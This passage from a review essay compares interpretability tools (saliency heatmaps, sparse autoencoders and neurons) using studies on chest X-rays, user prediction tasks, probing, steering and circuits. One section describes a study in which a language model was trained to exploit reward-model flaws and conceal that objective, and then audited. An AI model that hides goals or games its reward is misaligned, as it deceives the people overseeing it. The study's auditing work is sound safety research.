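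Huang and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a training penalty when an active feature did not stay clearly above its closest competitors on a paraphrase. On texts they had not used to develop the method, this raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555. Sensitivity rose only slightly in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 0.929 to 0.946, and did not improve in Gemma-2-9B. A rare feature in GPT-2 still became inactive on almost half of paraphrases. Some of this may be correct behaviour, because a feature for a particular word should become inactive when the word disappears. The test also averaged the activations over each text before applying the SAE, whereas researchers normally apply an SAE to one token at a time.

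### Where a feature is active and what activates it

In a vision transformer, the patches where a dictionary feature is most active may not show what activates it, because attention carries information between patches and the cause may be elsewhere in the image. Top examples can therefore also mislead researchers, who often mark those patches and assume that the feature represents what the patches show.

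In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) looked for the cause of a feature's activation at one patch by using AttnLRP to propagate relevance from that activation back to the image. One feature, which they called "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but the relevance lay on spilled pills elsewhere in the photograph. Someone who looked only at the active patch might have called it a floor feature.

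In a test of the maps, adding patches to a blank image in order of relevance restored the feature's activation more effectively than adding first the patches where the feature was most active. AttnLRP also did better than Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and a version of SHAP. Starting from a blank image raises the same concern as other removal tests, but both orderings were tested under the same conditions.

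Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 features in each layer for cases where the active patches and the relevance were in different places. These features were rare in early layers and most common at layer 22, where they made up about 14%. That figure depends on subjective judgement and on AttnLRP identifying the cause correctly. Attribution also explains only one activation in one image at a time. To learn whether "Despair" generally depends on spilled pills, researchers would have to edit the pills out of many photographs and measure the feature's activation again.

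### Testing the whole range of activations

To settle this question, researchers could ask people or a language model to predict activations on inputs from across a unit's whole activation range. One group would see the unit's top examples, another would see optimized images, and a third would see a mix of examples with weak, moderate and strong activation. The test inputs should include some that resemble the top examples but leave the unit inactive, and edited pairs that differ only in the supposed cause of the activation. If the group shown top examples predicted moderate activations and the effects of edits as well as the group shown mixed examples, describing units by their extremes would be justified. If it could predict only other extremes, researchers would need to state that limit in their descriptions.

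The same test should cover neurons, dictionary features and random directions from the same layer. Tian and colleagues and Huang and colleagues measured sensitivity only for dictionary features, so their results do not show whether neurons are more or less reliable than those features. Including random directions would show how much of the score people can get even when training did not single out the unit.

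## Do the explanations help people or improve results?

A heatmap or a dictionary can pass every test described so far and still be useless in practice, because its usefulness depends on the task and the alternatives. Without a heatmap, a person can still check the model's confidence, edit the input and rerun the model, or train a classifier for the task.

### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

Developers often show doctors a heatmap next to a classifier's diagnosis. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested how well seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LRP, locate ten kinds of finding. Outlines drawn by two radiologists served as the correct answers, and a separate group of radiologists did the same task as a human benchmark. The hit rate is how often the brightest point of a map, or the point a radiologist picked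 as most representative, falls inside the correct outline.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate averaged 29.4% lower than the radiologists', and was 65.9% lower for lung lesions. On a stricter measure, the overlap between outlines, it was significantly worse than the radiologists on five findings and significantly better on two. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places.

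The classifier was very good at recognizing support devices, with an AUROC of 0.969. AUROC is the probability that a positive case scores higher than a negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. But the brightest point on the Grad-CAM map lay on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM may have failed to show what the classifier used, or the classifier may have used something else in the picture. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which.

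If the task is just to find the abnormality, a network built to mark the abnormal region is a more direct tool than a saliency map. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared eight saliency methods with such networks, and all eight did worse. However, these networks need training images in which someone has already outlined the abnormalities.

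Doctors might also use a heatmap to notice when the classifier is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, using two classifiers trained on X-rays from one US hospital. They measured how concentrated each map was on the chest. If the chest covers 60% of the image and gets 90% of the attribution, the score is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the classifiers reported were false. The table shows how well two signals separated correct from false findings for one classifier, DenseNet-121.

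| Hospital | AUROC of the map's concentration | AUROC of the classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi (two hospitals) | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Adding the map to an error detector based on confidence made almost no difference at the first two sites and lowered the AUROC by 0.023 in Hanoi. The detector had learned from the training hospital's data that predictions with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, but the opposite was true in Hanoi.

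These Grad-CAM maps passed a randomization test, so a map can depend on what the network learned without showing when the network is mistaken. Chapagai and colleagues point out that one reason is that DenseNet-121 averages each channel over the whole image before its final layer, which makes the map a rearrangement of the class score and not independent evidence about it. Their measure is crude, though, because it counts a map that highlights the wrong lung as plausible, and no doctor looked at the maps.

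A study with doctors got a much better result. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then again with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading took about 25% less time. But some of the gain may come from reading the same images twice. Giving half the readers the heatmaps first would separate the effect of rereading from that of the heatmaps, and a group that saw only the network's answer would show whether the heatmaps added anything.

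### Predicting a classifier's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a better controlled experiment with 1,150 online participants. Each participant studied five images with the classifier's answers and one type of heatmap, then predicted its answers on seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times, with new images each time. For comparison, one group studied the images without heatmaps. Another got heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, in case having any heatmap made people pay more attention.

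Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The first told huskies from wolves, mostly by the background. The second told apart two families of leaves that look alike to most people. The third was an ordinary ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the table, a score of 1 means that people predicted the classifier's output as well as the group without heatmaps did.

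| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Covering up parts of the image | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

By the last session of the wolf task, participants who had seen Grad-CAM's maps were right 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen none. Only SmoothGrad was significantly better than no heatmap on both of the first two tasks, and no method helped on the fox task.

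Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps help only when knowing which part of an image the model used is enough to understand its decision, as with the snow behind a wolf but not with a fox's ear. Consistent with this, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions looked similar in the two classes. But the study included only three tasks, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the pattern.

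They also found that a map's score on a deletion test did not predict how much it helped people. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative. A good deletion score is therefore no substitute for testing whether the map helps people. Given the problems with deletion tests, though, this result doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant.

### Cues that nobody has suspected

LRP led researchers to the source tag on the horse pictures, which nobody had been looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether heatmaps can reliably reveal cues that nobody is looking for. They planted cues in the training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They classed a network as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to the associated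 class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

The results below are for the tag in hand X-rays, from which the network estimated a child's age group. The numbers are SSIM scores, and a higher score means two maps look more alike.

| Method | Network that uses the tag: map compared with the tag alone | Network that ignores the tag: same comparison | Maps of the two networks on images without a tag |
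|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The second column weakens the good results in the first, because the maps highlight the tag considerably even when the network doesn't use it. A person who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a sound network relies on it. Guided backpropagation marks the tag most clearly whether or not the network uses it, as expected from a method that tends to redraw the image. No method worked reliably for the blurred background.

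The last column represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images to look at. I would not put much weight on it as a measure of how well maps reveal hidden cues, if only because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

The search that found the source tag used pictures that contained the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues after all.

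Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants had been warned that such cues were possible. SmoothGrad therefore made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had both the warning and TCAV. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept the user has chosen, so it can only test for cues that someone has already thought of.

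### Dictionaries against simpler tools

Researchers have mostly tested dictionaries on concepts they could name in advance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page, and trained probes to perform them from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The sparse autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 dictionary features whose average activation differed most between the two answers. The baselines were five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the activations.

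To avoid choosing the best method after seeing the test results, the researchers imitated a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data and then measures it on new data. When SAE probes were among the options, this practitioner chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs also gave no average improvement when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, although they might be expected to help more in those conditions. When the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, such as being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

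This is not very surprising, because an SAE computes its features from the same activations that the baselines use. It therefore cannot add information, and its imperfect reconstruction suggests that it loses some. It could help only by presenting the information in a more convenient form.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a language model. An ordinary linear probe on the activations worked very well, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. Probes limited to a few SAE features did much worse on those unfamiliar requests. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

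Another use is steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it write about a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two Gemma models, with 500 concepts for each layer tested. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The total is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but an answer that includes the concept and scores 0 for fluency gets 0 overall.

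Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means, a simple method that subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, then adds a multiple of the result to the model's activations. SAEs also did worse than this method at detecting concepts.

The comparison was not quite even, because difference-in-means learned from labelled examples of each concept, while the SAE features had automatic descriptions that may not match what the features do when increased. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label the features, and came close to LoRA, one of the finetuning methods in AxBench. Choosing the wrong features therefore seems to have caused a good part of the original deficit. But the supervised procedure gives up the SAE's main attraction,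 that it needs no labels, and prompting had already beaten finetuning.

Kantamneni and colleagues also cite a positive result from a 2024 experiment. When labelled data was scarce, switching off SAE features was better than the baseline methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in programming).

### Searching for a planted objective

Someone who suspects that a model has a problem but does not know what it is has no examples of it to train a probe on and does not know what to ask for in a prompt. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set up this situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this objective. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model.

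Three of the teams found it, using techniques that included SAEs, prompts designed to provoke revealing answers, and searches of the training data. The SAE was useful because a team could see which features were active on a suspicious answer, then look up the training texts that activated the same features. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed.

This is the best evidence that dictionaries can help find an unsuspected problem, but it doesn't show how much they helped. The successful teams could combine several techniques, and the fourth team had neither the model's weights nor the training data. An ordinary text search might have led to the same documents.

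Still, the results suggest that finding an unknown problem is a different task from detecting or steering a known concept, and that a method can be poor at one and useful for the other. A simple method can target a concept directly when there are labelled examples, but without them an investigator can at least look through a list of readable features, as a large collection of heatmaps allowed for the source tag. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found evidence against this view: SAEs seemed promising for spotting spurious correlations and faulty datasets, but simple baselines could do about as well.

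### Old and new methods on the same task

None of the studies above compared how well people did the same task when some had heatmaps and others had a dictionary. Researchers could test this by planting different problems in copies of one image classifier. Some problems could be confined to one place in the image, like a tag, and others spread across it, like a blur. Some copies should have no problem, because Adebayo and colleagues showed how easily a heatmap can make a sound network look faulty.

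Each investigator would then get a randomly assigned set of tools and the same amount of time. All of them should be able to run the classifier on edited images and search the training data. One group would have only these tools, and the others would also get clustered LRP maps, optimized images of the network's units, or an SAE. As a control, another group should get an SAE with frozen random parts, like those of Korznikov and colleagues. The study would compare how many planted problems each group found, how long it took, and how often it reported a problem that was not there. It should also count the computing time needed to train the SAE, because the group without one could use that time to run more experiments.

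## Are neurons or dictionary features the better unit?

Most researchers who use dictionaries believe that a network's neurons are poor units for an explanation. If they are right, a dictionary's computing time and reconstruction errors are worth accepting. Arora and colleagues argue that neurons looked poor partly because earlier comparisons used the wrong activations and a weak attribution method.

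### Curves that no single neuron detects

Cammarata and colleagues had found that the curve neurons of InceptionV1 don't cover some orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers of the network, with two to eight times as many features as neurons, and tested the features on drawn curves. Some closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to curves at the missing orientations.

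The SAEs also split neurons that mix features. One neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the SAE split it mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty grew, the third feature weakened and the other two strengthened. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but a stronger penalty favours whichever features need the least total activity, whether or not the network treats the two orientations separately. Checking whether later layers use the two orientations differently would be a better test.

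Gorton describes the work as a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic comparison. It is still fairly strong evidence for this one family of features, because the orientation and radius of the drawn curves are known exactly.

### Vision transformers

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, made a broader comparison on CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer. They scored each unit's monosemanticity as the average similarity between pairs of images, measured by a separate vision model, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. A unit that responds only to parrots scores high, and one that responds to both phones and rulers scores low.

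The best of the transformer's own units scored 0.01 in every layer tested. The best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 0.86 even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had units, so the improvement doesn't depend on a larger dictionary. In a user study, 71 participants judged which of two sets of top images was more focused on one thing, and their choices matched the score 79% of the time.

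However, the comparison is unfair to neurons in two ways. First, the "units" were coordinates of the residual stream or of the model's final projection, and there was little reason to expect single coordinates to mean anything. Second, the score rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. If a coordinate runs from −4 to 4, an image with an activation of 0 gets 0.5, and a pair of such images gets a quarter of the weight of a pair at the maximum. An inactive SAE feature stays at 0 and adds nothing. Ordinary images therefore dominate the score for a coordinate but not for an SAE feature, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

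Other studies raise doubts about such scores. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared several common measures of vision SAEs, including the monosemanticity score, with an automated interpretability score adapted to image patches. The common measures correlated neither with this score nor with one another. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched SAE features to concepts that people had labelled, then tested the matches by changing those attributes. Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse, whereas Pach and colleagues' best scores generally rose with dictionary size.

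### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features by asking how many of each are needed to account for a behaviour. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, in four kinds of sentence:

| Beginning of the sentence | Correct verb | Verb if the subject changes number |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
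| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

In the second row, the subject that changes is "managers". For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the units and 40 other pairs to test them. A circuit consists of the k units with the highest attribution scores. Let m be the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one, and let ∅ stand for the model with every unit set to its average. Two scores describe the circuit:

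faithfulness = [m(circuit alone) − m(∅)] / [m(whole model) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(everything except the circuit) − m(∅)] / [m(whole model) − m(∅)]

Ideally, a circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (This completeness is unrelated to the Integrated Gradients axiom of the same name.) Suppose m is 4 for the whole model, 0 for the empty circuit ∅, 3.8 with only the circuit intact and 0.4 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then 0.95 and completeness is 0.1. Both scores are necessary because a model can have backups. If either of two groups of neurons can produce the correct verb without the other, a circuit containing just one group has a faithfulness of 1 but also a completeness of 1.

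Earlier comparisons had treated the outputs of an MLP layer as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the layer, just after the nonlinearity, and got similar scores with circuits about 100 times smaller. The circuits can be smaller because one neuron can affect several output coordinates. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and output weights of 0.5, −1 and 1.5 adds 1, −2 and 3 to three output coordinates. Describing its effect takes three units at the output but only one inside the layer.

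With Integrated Gradients as the attribution method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by switching to RelP, which replaces the ordinary gradient with LRP coefficients. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help SAEs on the residual stream.

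The advantage over MLP outputs also appeared in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where neurons came close to SAE features. It persisted in Llama when the method used only the original sentences, without the changed versions. But the sentences still came from the same few templates. The SAEs came from two public collections, so better-trained dictionaries might do better. The benchmark also omitted transcoders, the closest alternative to an MLP layer's neurons.

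A small circuit can still be hard to understand. One neuron in the agreement circuits responds to plural nouns in several languages, which is easy to interpret. Another has negative activations on plural subjects in English and positive ones on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Arora and colleagues describe positive and negative activations separately, which makes such neurons easier to interpret, but each neuron still responds to more than one kind of input. The connections are even harder to understand, since a circuit that specified them needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

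### Dallas and Austin without a dictionary

Arora and colleagues also repeated the best-known example of a dictionary-based graph, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and kept the 257 neurons whose relevance was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. They then used descriptions of each neuron, written by another program, to select 23 and sort them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

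They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, the model's top answer changed in a way that fitted the group's name. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the remaining group, "state", did not change the top answer.

Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions of this kind. This result is more convincing than the diagram because it covers many questions and involves no grouping by hand.

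The six groups are weaker evidence that neurons are easy to interpret. Arora and colleagues chose fewer than a tenth of the neurons, knew which groups Lindsey and colleagues had found, and had already removed 12 neurons that were active on every task. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds mainly to words ending in "un". However, Lindsey and colleagues also sorted their features by hand, so dictionary features share this disadvantage. The example shows that this chain of reasoning can be found without a dictionary.

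### Are single neurons harder to read?

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compare neurons with SAE features without reference to a particular circuit. They treat an MLP layer as a memory. Each neuron's input weights act as a key that determines how strongly the neuron responds, and its output weights are the value it adds to the residual stream. An SAE has the same form, so the same tests apply to both.

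The table shows results from two of these tests on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first is probing for properties such as sentiment. The second is absorption, which measures how much a simple concept, such as words beginning with S, is split among several units. Lower absorption scores are better.

| Units | Probing, Gemma | Probing, Llama | Absorption, Gemma | Absorption, Llama |
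|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.846 | 0.879 | 0.087 | 0.097 |
| Neurons | 0.827 | 0.876 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ten most active neurons only | 0.768 | 0.832 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Randomly initialized model | 0.798 | 0.837 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

Neurons do almost as well as SAE features at probing and better on absorption. But the random model also does well on both, so these tests provide little evidence about whether the units capture what the model has learned. Ye and colleagues also inspected units by hand and found that those representing concepts were almost as easy to find among neurons as among SAE features.

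The third row points to an advantage of dictionaries. In Gemma, the ten most active neurons explain only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, whereas the SAE explains 70%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because ten is a severe limit and the SAE was not held to it. Still, the result shows that the agreement circuits are sparse in the narrower sense that a few hundred neurons can account for the choice between two verbs, even if fully describing the layer's activity on one token takes many more.

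In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random SAE features. They found the neurons significantly less interpretable, because each neuron typically responded in several unrelated contexts. An automated rating of the units' specificity gave the same result. This conclusion is less favourable to neurons than Ye and colleagues' finding. The difference may come from the models, the layers or the way of judging, since neither group applied the other's tests.

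The two groups also draw opposite conclusions from similar observations. Templeton and colleagues compared SAE features with the neurons that correlated with them best and found almost no resemblance in meaning. They took this as a sign that the SAE had found something that inspecting neurons would have missed. Ye and colleagues found that most transcoder features have no close counterpart among the neurons, and suggest that these features may be artifacts of the transcoder. We would expect features without matching neurons under either explanation, superposition or artifacts, so the lack of a match doesn't show which is correct.

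### Different dictionaries for the same network

A trained network has one set of neurons, but many dictionaries can describe it. In the small network, h1 is never smaller than h2 on the data, so a dictionary of the neurons themselves and a dictionary of the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both rebuild every possible pair of activations exactly. A TopK SAE that can keep two features would have no error with either dictionary, so more data could never show which is right. The second dictionary has a lower L1 penalty, but that reason to choose it comes from the penalty and not from the network.

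Something similar happens in real SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose changed only the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights, and found substantially different features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues reach a related conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). A canonical unit would be one that any sound analysis of the network should arrive at. Dictionary size is one obstacle to finding such units, since larger dictionaries tend to contain narrower features.

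*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested how reproducibility depends on the amount of training data. They trained four types of SAE on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors from each of three language models, and compared each SAE with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired every feature with one reference feature twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. The table shows how often the two pairings agreed for Gemma-2-2B, and how often they agreed with both cosine similarities above 0.7.

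| Training data | Same partner, ReLU | Similar too, ReLU | Same partner, BatchTopK | Similar too, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that applies its limit across a batch of inputs instead of to each input. The first figure for each type is a weak sign of agreement. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature in the small run responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. Even the stricter test allows directions to be about 45 degrees apart.

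These figures may also overstate how reproducible features are. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries. Such matches would be very unlikely by chance among thousands of features, which suggests that the runs began from the same random weights. Runs with different seeds would probably agree less. However, agreement was still rising with more data, so two runs with the full 500 million might have much more in common.

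### Does it matter if a dictionary isn't unique?

The main reply is that a dictionary can be useful without being unique. Ghosh and colleagues' results support this, since different features performed similarly. With 25 to 50 million activation vectors, reconstruction and several other measures were already close to those of the reference SAE, although most BatchTopK features did not pass the stricter matching test.

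Other work suggests why dictionaries disagree. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Lan and others found that different dictionaries cover similar spaces even when their individual features differ. The same is true of the two dictionaries for the small network. Gerasimov and others found that the features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in small groups of directions that are reproducible. If these findings hold generally, much of the disagreement is about how to divide up the same information.

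How much reproducibility matters depends on how the features are used. An investigator looking for a hidden objective needs only one feature that leads to the relevant documents, and a different dictionary could provide another that does. But someone who claims that a model has a particular feature, counts its features, or plans to monitor one of them needs to know that the feature would appear again in another dictionary. For these uses, Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility explicitly.

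Neurons only partly avoid this problem. Anyone who examines the same network finds the same neurons, but the second version of the small network computes the same outputs with different neurons. Being reproducible also doesn't make a neuron a good unit, because a neuron can consistently respond to the same four unrelated things.

For tracing behaviour through the MLP layers of a language model, the evidence favours trying neurons first, because they need no extra training and have no reconstruction error. Dictionaries have a stronger case in the residual stream and for features spread over many neurons, like the missing curves.

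### A comparison on equal terms

A decisive experiment would apply RelP to neurons and transcoder features in the same models, on ordinary text as well as templates. Researchers would train each transcoder with several seeds and include partly frozen transcoders as a control. They would compare how many neurons and how many features are needed to reach the same faithfulness and completeness, counting the transcoder's error terms as part of its circuit.

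The second step would be to test whether people can use the circuits. Readers who aren't told whether a unit is a neuron or a transcoder feature would describe it from examples across its whole activation range, then predict how changing it affects the model's answers on new prompts. If neurons did as well as transcoder features, there would be little reason to train a dictionary for MLP layers. Transcoders would be worth training if their features gave better predictions with every seed, even though no two dictionaries were identical.

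Some of the test models should contain known features that researchers have deliberately spread over many neurons. Dictionaries should have their greatest advantage on such features, and subject-verb agreement may never require a model to spread features this way.
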